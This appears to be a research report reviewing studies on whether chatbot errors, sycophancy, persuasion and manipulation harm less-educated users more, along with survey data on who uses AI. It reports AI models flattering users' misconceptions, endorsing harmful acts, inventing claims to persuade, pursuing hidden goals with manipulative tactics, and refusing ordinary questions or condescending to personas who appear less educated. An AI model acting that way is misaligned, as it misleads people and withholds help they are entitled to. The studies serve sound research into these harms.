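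Participants still varied in their tendency to agree with wrong answers after Yazan and colleagues adjusted for trust, literacy and the other traits they measured. On a question where a typical participant had a 50% chance of agreeing, they estimated that someone one standard deviation more inclined to agree had an 81% chance, and someone one standard deviation less inclined had 19%. Something their models left out must explain this variation. Schooling is one candidate, along with knowledge of the subject, patience and how much a person cared about the task.

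A rough calculation suggests that the gap between more and less educated people could be large enough to matter. Suppose that schooling affects acceptance only because better-educated people tend to have higher fluid intelligence, with a correlation of 0.3 (an invented figure). Shaw and Nave's estimates would then imply that each additional standard deviation of schooling multiplies the odds of following a wrong answer by about 0.74. If a typical person follows it 79% of the time, ignoring cases where people rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong, someone one standard deviation above average in schooling would follow it about 73% of the time and someone one standard deviation below about 83%, a gap of 10 percentage points.

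But trust had a stronger effect than fluid intelligence, and better-educated people could trust chatbots either more or less than others do. If schooling and trust had a correlation of 0.2, better-educated people's extra trust would cancel almost all of their advantage in reasoning. If the correlation were −0.2, the gap would double to about 20 points. Results from Kelley and colleagues hint that the link between trust and social background is weak. Demographic details, including age and household income, accounted for less than 4% of the variability in their analysis of trust and beliefs about AI mistakes. But income is only a rough stand-in for education, and even a correlation of 0.2 would account for just 4% of the variation in trust.

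## Do flattery and persuasion by AI work better on less-educated users?

In the experiments with faulty chatbots, researchers decided which answers would be wrong. With sycophancy, the error depends on what the user already believes. A chatbot will probably answer correctly if someone asks whether antibiotics cure flu, but it may go along with the mistake if they say they are treating their flu with leftover antibiotics and ask how many to take.

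Flattery and persuasion are the most promising link between the knowledge gap hypothesis and unequal harm, because people who know less about a subject will tend to bring more mistakes to the conversation.

### Errors that start with the user

The chance that a chatbot confirms something false can be written as:

chance of a false confirmation = chance the user states a misconception × chance the model agrees

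Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot agrees with 20% of the misconceptions users state. A user who states a misconception in 30% of their questions gets a false confirmation on 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of them. A user who does so in 10% of their questions gets one on 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. The first user therefore gets this kind of error three times as often, even though the chatbot agrees with misconceptions at the same rate for both.

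Knowledge also affects whether the user catches the error. People have little reason to doubt an answer they already believed, so both users will miss most false confirmations. But someone who knows the subject well may notice that the answer conflicts with something else they know. If the first user misses 95% of false confirmations and the second misses 75%, they will accept errors on 5.7% and 1.5% of their questions, respectively, so the first user will do so nearly four times as often.

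However, when a chatbot confirms a mistaken belief the user already holds, the harm is that the user becomes more confident in it and misses a correction. Less knowledgeable users lose more from this flattery because they have more to gain from an honest chatbot.

All of this concerns knowledge of a subject, so it applies to less-educated users only to the extent that they hold more misconceptions about the subjects they ask about.

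### Novices with a flattering chatbot

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested how chatbot sycophancy affected 24 undergraduates who were new to machine learning. Each student tried to fix two programs, one that predicted incomes and one that predicted wine quality. The researchers had planted four mistakes in each. Students had 10 to 15 minutes per program, and used a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic for one and a version without that instruction for the other.

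With the less sycophantic chatbot, students achieved on average 49% of the improvement possible from fixing every planted mistake. With the sycophantic one, they achieved 5%, which was not significantly different from zero.

Before and after each task, students also rated how sure they were that 12 statements about the program were true. Their ratings moved towards the truth on points they had been wrong about when they used the less sycophantic chatbot, but not when they used the sycophantic one. The number of statements they got right did not differ significantly, so the effect was on how firmly they held their beliefs. Students expressed misconceptions to both chatbots, and relied on both, about equally often, but they spent more of their time following bad advice when they used the sycophantic one.

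Most of the students did not notice that one of the chatbots was sycophantic. When interviewers asked about differences between the two, 71% of the students either had noticed none (12 students) or mentioned something unrelated, such as formatting (5 students). Some thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it poor questions. Students rated the two chatbots as about equally helpful and reliable.

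These university students, aged 20 to 23, were new to machine learning but did not lack schooling. The study had no experts for comparison, so it shows that sycophancy can harm novices, but not that it harms them more than other people. Bo and colleagues adjusted for students' scores on a short knowledge test, but did not test whether sycophancy harmed low scorers more. They found that it did less damage to the beliefs of students who often used chatbots. Familiarity with the subject did not predict who noticed the sycophancy, though 24 people are too few to rule out a link.

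The gap between 49% and 5% is probably larger than sycophancy would cause in ordinary use. A separate model with access to the solutions identified a student's wrong beliefs for both chatbots. An ordinary chatbot would have to identify them itself, and would sometimes fail to correct a student only because it had missed the error.

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) comes closer to testing whether knowing a topic protects people. It reports an experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates by preference instead of choosing one. Participants got AI search results that favoured or opposed the policy, in a neutral or highly sycophantic tone. One-sided information strongly affected their attitudes, and sycophancy had a smaller effect. Both effects were weaker among people who had come across ranked-choice voting before.

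That fits the idea that knowledge matters, but having heard of a voting system is not the same as having more schooling. People who already knew the policy may also have had firmer opinions about it, making them harder to persuade of anything, including the truth.

### Advice about personal conflicts

People also ask chatbots whether they behaved badly in an argument, and often no fact they could have learned in school would settle the question. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on such advice with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that took either their side or the other side. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

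Participants used seven-point scales to rate how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends. The table shows the estimated effect of a sycophantic reply on each rating, compared with a non-sycophantic one.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a neutral tone | +2.07 | −1.34 |
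| Imagined dispute, with the reply said to come from a person or an AI | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real dispute, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, but still substantial for a single conversation. Neither a warmer tone nor the belief that a human had written the reply significantly changed these effects. Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

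The comparison exaggerates the effect of flattery alone. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, explain that they instructed one live chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The difference between the two groups therefore includes the effect of criticism as well as flattery. A chatbot that took no side would have helped to separate the two effects.

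In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues list age, gender, race, personality, attitudes to AI, how much people used it and how many AI models they had heard of among the traits they recorded, but not education. Adjusting for the listed traits hardly changed the results, and they concluded that anyone can be susceptible. Since none of these traits mattered much, a very large effect of education would be somewhat surprising, but the data can't rule one out.

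The effects did vary with how people saw AI. In the 2026 article, Cheng and colleagues report that sycophancy had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective and on those with more positive attitudes to AI. In the ranked-choice voting experiment, people who tended to think of machines as objective were also more easily swayed by biased content, but those who trusted AI more were less easily swayed. If less-educated people are more likely to see a chatbot as impartial, flattery could affect them more, but they might equally be more suspicious of it.

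Flattery can also affect people's opinions of themselves. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* adds that people enjoyed these chatbots because they felt validated. Knowing a subject may give little protection, because an expert can enjoy praise as much as a beginner.

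Sycophantic AI advice can move people away from their initial leanings. The website Human Progress quotes the summary of an experiment in which 1,500 participants made decisions in 30 settings from economics and the social sciences. The model flattered them and mostly offered points in favour of what they already leaned towards, but on average its advice moved them the other way, which most of the experts surveyed had not predicted.

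This could happen if people already know the arguments for their own side. Suppose a chatbot gives someone seven points in favour of their view and three against. If they already knew the seven but not the three, everything they learn counts against their view. People who have met fewer opposing arguments would then gain more from the advice, even though it was biased towards their view. If less-educated people have usually met fewer of them, a mildly sycophantic chatbot could help them more than it helps others. This is only a possible explanation, but it shows why the amount of sycophancy matters, since a chatbot that only agreed would not have this benefit.

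### How sycophantic are current models?

Cheng and colleagues also measured sycophancy in 11 models. On average, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. They sided with the user in 51% of Reddit disputes where the community had judged the user to be in the wrong, and endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The 49% and 47% figures exclude the many answers that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved.

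The researchers tested these models between March and August 2025, and several generations have been released since. Some developers had already reacted to the problem. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it was too sycophantic, according to Bo and colleagues. But the climate research presented in November 2026 showed that sycophancy persists.

That research tested what happens when users keep disagreeing with a correct answer. It didn't measure the rate the formula uses, which is how often a model agrees with a mistake that someone mentions once in passing. That rate is probably much lower. If developers cut it from 20% to 5%, the two users in the example would get false confirmations on 1.5% and 0.5% of their questions. The gap would shrink from 4 percentage points to 1, but the less knowledgeable user would still get three times as many false confirmations.

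### How schooling could make flattery worse

The formula depends on how often users state their misconceptions, not how often they hold them, because the model can't agree with a misconception that the user doesn't mention. Bo and colleagues found in pilot tests that when people asked something open, such as "tell me what's wrong with the code", the sycophantic chatbot behaved much like the other one. For the main experiment, they therefore had students write down their own theories first.

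Someone who knows they know little may ask what to do, while someone with a degree may arrive with a theory and want it confirmed. Suppose the less knowledgeable user in the example holds a misconception relevant to 30% of their questions but mentions it only a third of the time. They would get a false confirmation 0.3 × 1/3 × 0.2 = 2% of the time. A user who holds misconceptions relevant to only 10% of their questions but always mentions them would get one just as often. If better-educated users are more confident in their theories, this could cancel their advantage in knowledge.

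More-educated users may also give the chatbot better arguments to repeat back to them. If a user writes three paragraphs defending a mistaken reading of a contract, a sycophantic model can return the same argument polished, perhaps with supporting examples. That could be more convincing than a simple "yes, you're right". On disputed political topics, where opposing sides are often further apart among educated people, these users may also hold their errors more firmly and be less willing to accept a correction. None of these experiments compared how people with different amounts of schooling phrase their questions, so this is plausible but unproven.

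Good reasoning helped people reject a chatbot's wrong answers to puzzles, but it may protect them less against flattery. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a theoretical model in which even an "Ideal Bayesian", an imaginary person who always adjusts their beliefs correctly to new evidence, could spiral into a delusion. The person suggests an idea, the chatbot affirms it, and the person becomes more confident and suggests a bolder version, which the chatbot also affirms.

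A simplified calculation shows one way this can happen. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that they have found a hidden pattern in stock prices. They assume a chatbot agrees with 90% of true ideas and 30% of false ones. Agreement is then three times as likely if the idea is true, so they should triple their estimated odds of being right each time the chatbot agrees. Their confidence rises from 60% to 82% after one agreement and to 93% after two, if they treat the second as fresh evidence.

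But if the chatbot would have agreed with anything, its agreement is not evidence, and the person should have stayed at 60%. They calculated correctly from a wrong assumption about the chatbot. In an everyday example from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a user is likely to get an encouraging answer whether they ask if films are getting longer or if films are getting shorter. Users don't need much schooling to try both questions and discover the problem. This may be why sycophancy harmed students who used chatbots often less than it harmed others, although the two groups could have differed in other ways.

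### When the AI is trying to persuade

A sycophantic chatbot reinforces what people already think, while a persuasive one tries to change it. The reception-acceptance model gives some reason to expect less politically aware people to be easier to persuade in a chat. But the largest experiments on AI persuasion have mostly compared different chatbots rather than different kinds of users.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models. The models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. Telling the model to give plenty of facts and evidence was the most effective instruction, moving opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 when researchers told it only to be as persuasive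 as it could. For one model, between 36% and 42% of the change remained a month later.

The models often got facts wrong. When the researchers combined the methods that worked best, the models moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points and made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% (six or seven) were inaccurate. A typical conversation had 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate.

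Inaccuracy itself did not seem to make the models more persuasive. In one part of the study, Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up information. It made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. Models apparently became less accurate as a side effect of making more claims, and people accepted the false claims about as readily as the true ones.

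It's unclear whether education makes people more or less susceptible to persuasion by AI. Less-educated people may know fewer facts to dispute a claim with. But if a model persuades people by giving them a lot of information, those who take in more of it could be persuaded more. If the knowledge gap hypothesis is right, better-educated people would tend to take in more.

The main results do not compare participants by education, but the study did test personalisation. Giving some models information about the participant, such as their age, gender, political views and reasons for their initial opinion, made the models only 0.4 points more persuasive on average. This suggests that tailoring arguments to different groups makes little difference. It does not show that the groups are equally persuadable, because tailoring would also make no difference if one group accepted every argument and another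 rejected them all.

The gap could also grow as AI gets more persuasive. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI is already more persuasive than human experts. But if most people are eventually persuaded by a strong enough persuader, the differences between them will shrink, as they do with errors that almost nobody can spot.

### Manipulation

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, studied persuasion that bypasses people's reasoning instead of appealing to it. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two health supplements. A third read cards that argued for one side. Another third talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden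 goal of promoting one side. The rest talked to the same model after it was instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

Some participants initially favoured the option that the cards or the AI argued against. The table shows roughly how many of them switched sides.

| Subject | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI with a hidden goal and manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
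| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The AI had by far the largest effect on investment decisions. In policy discussions, telling it to be manipulative raised the share of its replies that used manipulative tactics from 9% to 30%, but did not make it significantly more persuasive. People tended to change their minds less in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt. In health, however, the manipulative version converted more people than either the cards or the version without that instruction.

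One fund was safer and the other offered higher returns, so a reasonable person could choose either, and switching between them was not necessarily a mistake. The experiment measured how easily people changed their minds, not how badly they would fare if an AI recommended a fraudulent investment.

In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India differed significantly in susceptibility from those in Britain or the United States, although not always in the same direction. For example, they were less likely to strengthen their existing views on policy and health but more likely to commit money. These countries differ in language, income, politics and experience with AI as well as schooling, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of education.

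Akbulut and colleagues also gave everyone a questionnaire on AI literacy, and asked those choosing investments three questions about interest, inflation and the risk of owning a single company's shares. Their main statistical tests compare only the versions of the experiment and the countries. Further analysis of the answers could show whether people who understood investment were harder to sway, though it would measure financial knowledge rather than schooling.

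*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) calls for larger and more diverse samples from beyond "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) populations. Research on WEIRD samples tends to miss people with little schooling, among others.

Simulated users can't easily replace real ones. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) compares human and simulated targets when an AI tries to talk them into giving it money. OpenAI had reported success rates of up to 57% when one of its models tried this on another, but only 32.4% of untrained human participants gave in. Akbulut and colleagues also used simulated users, to measure how often an AI would resort to manipulation. They instructed some to play people who know little about the topic and usually accept advice, and others to play people who know just as little but resist it. How readily these users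 give way therefore depends on the researchers' instructions.

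## Do less-educated users meet more AI errors?

The number of AI errors a person meets depends on how many questions they ask and what share of the answers are wrong, the first two terms of the harm formula. Better-educated people are more likely to use AI, so they probably meet more errors in total. It is less certain whether chatbots give less-educated users worse answers, and the most detailed study tested models from 2024.

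### Who uses AI

The research organisation NORC polled more than 1,000 American adults in each of three months of 2025. The table, from its *AI Adoption Report* (2026), shows the share who used AI at least occasionally.

| Use and schooling | April | August | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, high school or less | 39% | 51% | 50% |
| Personal, some college | 50% | 58% | 60% |
| Personal, bachelor's degree or more | 59% | 68% | 78% |
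| At work, high school or less | 27% | 43% | 38% |
| At work, some college | 36% | 40% | 48% |
| At work, bachelor's degree or more | 58% | 63% | 74% |

Use rose in every group between April and November, but most among graduates. The gap in personal use between the top and bottom groups fell from 20 points to 17, then rose to 28. If the three groups were about equal in size, chance could have produced the net change of 8 points, so the polls don't prove that the gap grew, but they give no sign that it is closing. A 2025 Brookings Institution survey, reported by The EDU Ledger, also points towards a widening gap. In that survey, 55% of people with a bachelor's degree said they were using AI more than a year earlier, compared with 27% of high-school graduates and 24% of people who had not finished high school.

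Tichenor and colleagues predicted this pattern for knowledge. The gap in AI use can't keep widening, because once nearly all graduates use AI, only the other groups' use can grow much.

There was a similar divide at work in March 2026. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 46% of workers with a bachelor's degree had used AI on the job to interpret, translate or summarise information, compared with 16% of those with a high-school diploma or less. Among workers who used AI at all, 75% of the graduates had done so in the previous week, compared with 59% of the least-educated group.

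Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports that 49% of people in the European Union with a high level of education had used generative AI in the three months before the 2025 survey, compared with 26% of those with a medium level and 22% of those with little or no formal education. Eurostat first asked about AI that year, so there is no trend yet. The survey covered people aged 16 to 74, and many 16-year-olds have a low level of education only because they are still at school. Young people are also the heaviest users, so the gap among adults who have finished their education is probably wider than these figures suggest. This may also help explain why Ireland was the only EU country analysed by Euronews (2026) where people with a low level of education used AI tools the most.

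Grouping everyone with a high-school diploma or less can hide differences within that group. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports separate figures for people with and without a diploma, using Census Bureau data from June 2025. Among people who had not finished high school, 29.6% said that someone in their household had used AI in the past two months, compared with 46.1% of people with a high-school diploma. The group that causes the most concern about AI errors was therefore the least likely to live in a household that had used AI.

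### How much people use it

The share of people who use AI is only a rough guide to how many answers they get. An earlier edition, NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2025), found that in August 2025 people at different education levels were about equally likely to use AI every day in their personal lives. Graduates were ahead mainly in occasional use.

That matters because daily users probably ask most of the questions. Suppose that 19% of each group used AI daily, the overall figure that month. Suppose also, using invented figures, that daily users asked 30 personal questions a month and other users asked 3. Every 100 people with a high-school education or less would then ask 666 questions, and every 100 graduates would ask 717. Graduates would be a third more likely to use AI but would ask only 8% more questions. Questions they ask at work would add to their total, and the groups' rates of daily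 use may have diverged since August. Still, the gap in the number of errors people meet could be much smaller than the gap in the share of people who use AI.

### Avoiding a chatbot

Ulloa, Kulshrestha and Kacperski's *Opting out of generative AI* recorded what 1,636 people in Germany did during a survey in September 2023, rather than relying on their own accounts of their behavior. The researchers randomly assigned participants to write their opinion of a renewable energy law, look the law up with an ordinary online search, or ask Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web. They counted people as avoiding the task if they abandoned the survey at that point or submitted something unrelated.

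In the writing group, 16.8% of people avoided the task, compared with 30.9% in the search group and 51% in the chatbot group. Among the least educated people in the chatbot group, an estimated 74% or so avoided it. Schooling still predicted avoidance after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, earlier experience with chatbots and beliefs about how useful and easy chatbots were.

Some of this avoidance was probably reluctance to do online research of any kind. Relative to the writing task, avoidance rose with less schooling almost as steeply for ordinary search as for the chatbot. Participants also had to submit a link to their conversation, so someone who used Perplexity but couldn't copy the link would have counted as avoiding it. In 2023, only 28% of the least educated participants had ever used a chatbot, compared with 61% of those with a university degree, but many people have tried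 one since.

The study also suggests that other research could miss a gap in how well people with different amounts of schooling cope with a chatbot, because those who would have struggled had left. If three quarters of the least educated participants drop out when they have to use a chatbot, only about 20 would remain in this experiment, and they are likely to be unusually confident or interested.

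People with less schooling also tend to trust AI less. In November 2025, NORC found that 41% of people with a high-school education or less had at least some trust in information from AI, compared with 61% of graduates. Trust matters here because more trusting people were much more likely to follow wrong advice in Shaw and Nave's experiments. But people who never use AI trust it least, and a chatbot can't mislead them. Only 20% of them had at least some trust in it, compared with about 68% of users. On those figures, the difference in use alone would produce 13 or 14 points of the 20-point gap between the education groups. Among people who use AI, the difference in trust may be fairly small.

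### AI answers in search results

People who avoid chatbots can still encounter AI answers, because search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, 60% said they read such summaries, while 49% said they used chatbots (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Another 10% were not sure whether they had read one, so the true share of readers may be higher.

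The difference could be especially large for health questions. In a poll by KFF, a health policy research organisation, 68% of adults had looked for health information with a search engine in the past year and 32% had used AI, according to TribLive. HAP's *Chatbots and Health Advice* (2026) points out that people who use search engines may get AI-generated results without looking for them. KFF had similarly warned that its figures for AI use in an older poll may have left out people who used AI without knowing it.

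AI search summaries probably make exposure to AI errors more equal. People have to choose to open a chatbot, and those with less schooling do so less often, but a summary appears to anyone who searches. The size of this effect depends on how often people in each group search and whether they read past the summary. Pew's report breaks down chatbot use by income (41% of lower-income adults and 66% of upper-income adults use one) but gives no such breakdown for summaries.

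In the harm formula, each summary someone reads should count as an answer to a question. A person who has never used a chatbot might read several summaries a day. Because they didn't choose to consult an AI, they may not think to check a summary as they would a chatbot's reply.

### What people ask about

Wrong answers about health can matter a great deal, and less-educated Americans are less likely to use chatbots for health. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports that in June 2026, 44% of college graduates used chatbots for at least one health purpose, compared with 34% of people with some college education and 23% of those with a high-school education or less. Another KFF poll, described in Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*, also found that better-educated adults were more likely to turn to AI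 for health advice, while people without a degree were more likely to turn to social media at least once a month. They may therefore see fewer chatbot errors about health but more errors from other people.

These figures show how many people bring health questions to a chatbot, but not how hard the questions are. "What is a normal temperature?" is much easier to answer correctly than a question about combining three medicines. Someone who knows little about health might ask more easy questions, because they don't know the answers, or might leave out details needed to answer a hard question, as some participants did in the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues.

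People also now use chatbots more as a source of facts. *ConsistencyAI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that information-seeking grew from 14% of ChatGPT use in July 2024 to 24% a year later. A request for information is more likely to produce a factual error than a request for a poem, so this shift increases the number of factual errors people meet even if the error rate on factual questions and the total number of requests stay the same.

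### Does the same question get a worse answer?

A chatbot's answers to the same question might vary in quality depending on who appears to be asking. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested this with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, a much smaller model. They put a short biography before each multiple-choice question and compared the model's answers with those it gave without one. The biographies described people who differed in education, command of English and country.

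The researchers used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. The supposed users in the main experiment included a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston; Jimmy, from a small Texas town, who hadn't had "much schoolin'" and liked fishing and fixing old cars; and Alexei, from a Russian village, who had little schooling and wrote broken English.

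On the misconception questions, all three models were significantly less accurate for the less-educated users than when given no user biography. On the science questions, Claude was significantly less accurate for both less-educated users, Llama 3 was significantly less accurate only for the one who was not a native English speaker, and GPT-4 was not significantly less accurate for either. Accuracy fell most for users with both little schooling and poor English.

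Jimmy and the neuroscientist differ in much more than schooling, including dialect, job and hobbies. Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore also tested the models with pairs of biographies that had the same hobbies and very similar wording but different levels of education. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model and questions | No biography | American, more schooling | American, less schooling | Iranian, more schooling | Iranian, less schooling |
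|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, misconceptions | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, science | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, misconceptions | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, science | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3, misconceptions | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3, science | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

GPT-4's accuracy was almost the same for all the users. Claude's accuracy was about 2.4 points lower for the less-educated American than for the better-educated one on both sets of questions. For the Iranian users, the gap was 11 points on misconceptions and more than 25 on science. Llama 3 got worse at science with any biography, and did better for the less-educated American than for the better-educated one. This suggests that the added text itself lowered its accuracy, whoever the user was.

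In the comparison that best isolated schooling, having less of it made little difference for American users. The large effect appeared in one model, for less-educated users who were also foreign.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues calculated accuracy as a share of all questions, including those a model refused to answer, so some of the missing correct answers were refusals rather than errors. Across the experiments, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less-educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It refused 3.0% from less-educated Americans and 3.3% from better-educated ones. GPT-4 almost never refused, and Llama 3 refused less-educated foreign users about as often as users with no biography.

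For example, Claude declined to tell a less-educated foreign user when ovulation usually occurs or which process powers a nuclear plant, though it answered the same questions for others. The researchers found mocking or condescending language in about 44% of the responses they examined from Claude to less-educated users. A refusal is not an error in the harm formula because it gives the person nothing false to believe, but it does deprive them of a correct answer.

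Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training may have caused these differences. Developers adjust models to give answers that human raters prefer, and raters who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe. A model could then learn to give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated. Training might also make a model less likely to answer people it could mislead. Neither explanation fits GPT-4's nearly equal scores well, unless its developers trained it differently.

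### Biographies and real users

Few people describe themselves to a chatbot before asking a question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up is unusual and that their caricatured biographies may exaggerate the results.

In some replies, Claude also seems to have taken the biography as a part to play rather than as a description of the person asking. Asked how to beat inflation, it answered that "in my village" people did not worry about such complicated money matters. Asked about a type of egg, it replied in a thick rural accent that its own schooling had been more practical. A model playing a villager who knows no biology will get biology questions wrong. This is unlikely to happen when a real person with little schooling simply types a question, so some of the measured gap may come from the method.

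Real users reveal hints about themselves through their spelling, vocabulary and choice of subject. They may also mention their job or ask for simpler wording. Each hint is weaker than a biography, but a long conversation contains many of them, and chatbots that remember earlier conversations can accumulate more. Poole-Dayan and colleagues were particularly concerned about this memory. Researchers could test whether these hints affect accuracy by taking real questions from people with known levels of schooling, correcting the spelling and grammar in a copy of each question, and comparing the accuracy of the answers to the two versions.

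The models in this study are now several generations old, so its figures don't describe current chatbots. A more recent experiment, in November 2025, tested 25 models with profiles that included education, but it measured how similar the answers were in meaning rather than how accurate they were. Banyas and colleagues asked each model for five facts on each of 15 topics, on behalf of 100 invented Americans. The models' average similarity scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.91, where 1 means identical. Because models vary their answers anyway, the researchers also asked 100 times on behalf of the same person. They concluded that a profile can change the content of an answer as well as its style.

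Banyas and colleagues deliberately did not check accuracy, so the differences they found between answers may not be errors. A nurse and a retired miner who ask about vaccines, for example, might get different facts that are all true. The profiles also varied in age, sex, marital status and occupation, so the scores don't isolate the effect of schooling. The experiment shows that newer models can still change their answers based on who seems to be asking, but not that they give less-educated people more errors.

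Language may be a more consistent cause of unequal answers. *Facts Do Care About Your Language* (2025) tested the Llama 3.1 models on 54 questions suitable for middle and high-school pupils and found poorer performance in languages other than English. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes similar problems in Swahili and Burmese, and much lower accuracy on questions about Ethiopian culture in Amharic than on questions about the United States. In countries where people learn English mainly at school, those with less schooling are less able to switch to English, the language in which chatbots work best. They would therefore get more errors even if the chatbot had no information about them. Less-educated people whose first language is English would not be affected.

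### Use and accuracy together

The kind of question often affects the error rate more than who asks it. When given no user biography, GPT-4 failed to answer correctly about 4% of the science questions and 19% of the misconception questions, while changing the user's schooling moved its score by less than one point. At those rates, it would get about 5% of questions wrong for someone who asked 10% misconception questions and 90% science questions, and about 8% wrong for someone whose mix was 30% and 70%. If a larger share of less-educated people's questions touch on common misconceptions, they will meet more errors per question, even from a chatbot that treats everyone alike.

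Error rates on everyday questions are harder to measure than exam scores because they depend on the subject and on what counts as an error. For example, the 5.9% error rate in NPR's pre-election test of seven chatbots includes only errors that could have misled a voter.

In NORC's November poll, graduates were 1.56 times as likely to use AI in their personal lives as people with a high-school education or less. If users in both groups asked the same number of questions, the less-educated group would meet more errors in total only if wrong answers were more than 1.56 times as common for them. The tests that varied only schooling allow twelve comparisons, covering three models, two sets of questions and two countries. The less-educated user's rate of wrong or missing answers was more than 1.56 times the more-educated user's in only one comparison, Claude's science answers to the Iranian users,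 where it was nearly six times as high.

But the threshold depends heavily on how many questions people ask. If graduates asked only 8% more personal questions in total, as in the example with equal daily use, wrong answers would need to be 1.08 times as common for the less-educated group. For the American users, Claude would pass this threshold on both sets of questions, with wrong answers 1.4 times as common for science and 1.1 times as common for misconceptions. GPT-4 would not pass it on either set.

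## Is the same error costlier for less-educated users, and do AI's benefits make up for it?

The harm from an error the user misses depends partly on the user's money and access to help. If a chatbot gives two people the wrong deadline for a tax form, one may have an accountant who notices in time, or savings to pay the fine, and the other may have neither. American surveys show that people with less schooling tend to have smaller savings. The evidence on who can get a second opinion mostly compares people by income rather than schooling.

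The same people may also gain more from right answers, because they have fewer other places to get them.

### Savings and second opinions

According to the Federal Reserve's *Report on the Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households*, 55% of American adults had three months' emergency savings in 2025. The share was 42% among people with only a high-school diploma and 21% among those who had not finished high school. Since 2015, the overall share had risen from 47%, while the share among people without a diploma had fallen from 23%.

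The divide is similar for smaller sums. Financer's *Emergency Fund Statistics 2026* (2026), citing Federal Reserve figures, reports that 26% of adults without a high-school diploma could cover a $400 expense with cash or its equivalent, compared with 51% of those with a diploma and 81% of those with a bachelor's degree.

Suppose a wrong answer costs everyone $400, and people who can't cover it pay another $200 (an invented figure) in interest and late fees. The average cost would be $548 for people without a diploma, $498 for people with one and $438 for graduates. The least-educated group would lose 1.25 times as much per error as graduates. To reach the tipping point of about 1.8 times from the earlier example of the school-leaver and the graduate, the extra costs would have to be about $800, twice the original loss. Late fees will rarely add up to that much, but the costs of an eviction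 could.

This calculation measures losses in dollars and assumes that everyone initially loses the same amount. Graduates often have more money at stake, as the victims of investment fraud did, so bad financial advice may cost them more. But a $400 loss is 40% of a person's savings if they have $1,000 and 4% if they have $10,000, so less-educated users could lose fewer dollars per error and still suffer more hardship.

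A second opinion can stop an error before it does harm. In late 2025, the research organisation West Health and the pollster Gallup surveyed 5,660 American adults. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports that among people who had used AI for health advice in the previous 30 days, 84% still saw a health care provider, but 14% had skipped a visit because of what the AI told them. Of the users with incomes under $24,000, 32% had turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those with incomes of $180,000 or more. Overall, 11% of users believed that AI had given them unsafe advice, but some may have been mistaken, and the figure excludes errors that users didn't notice.

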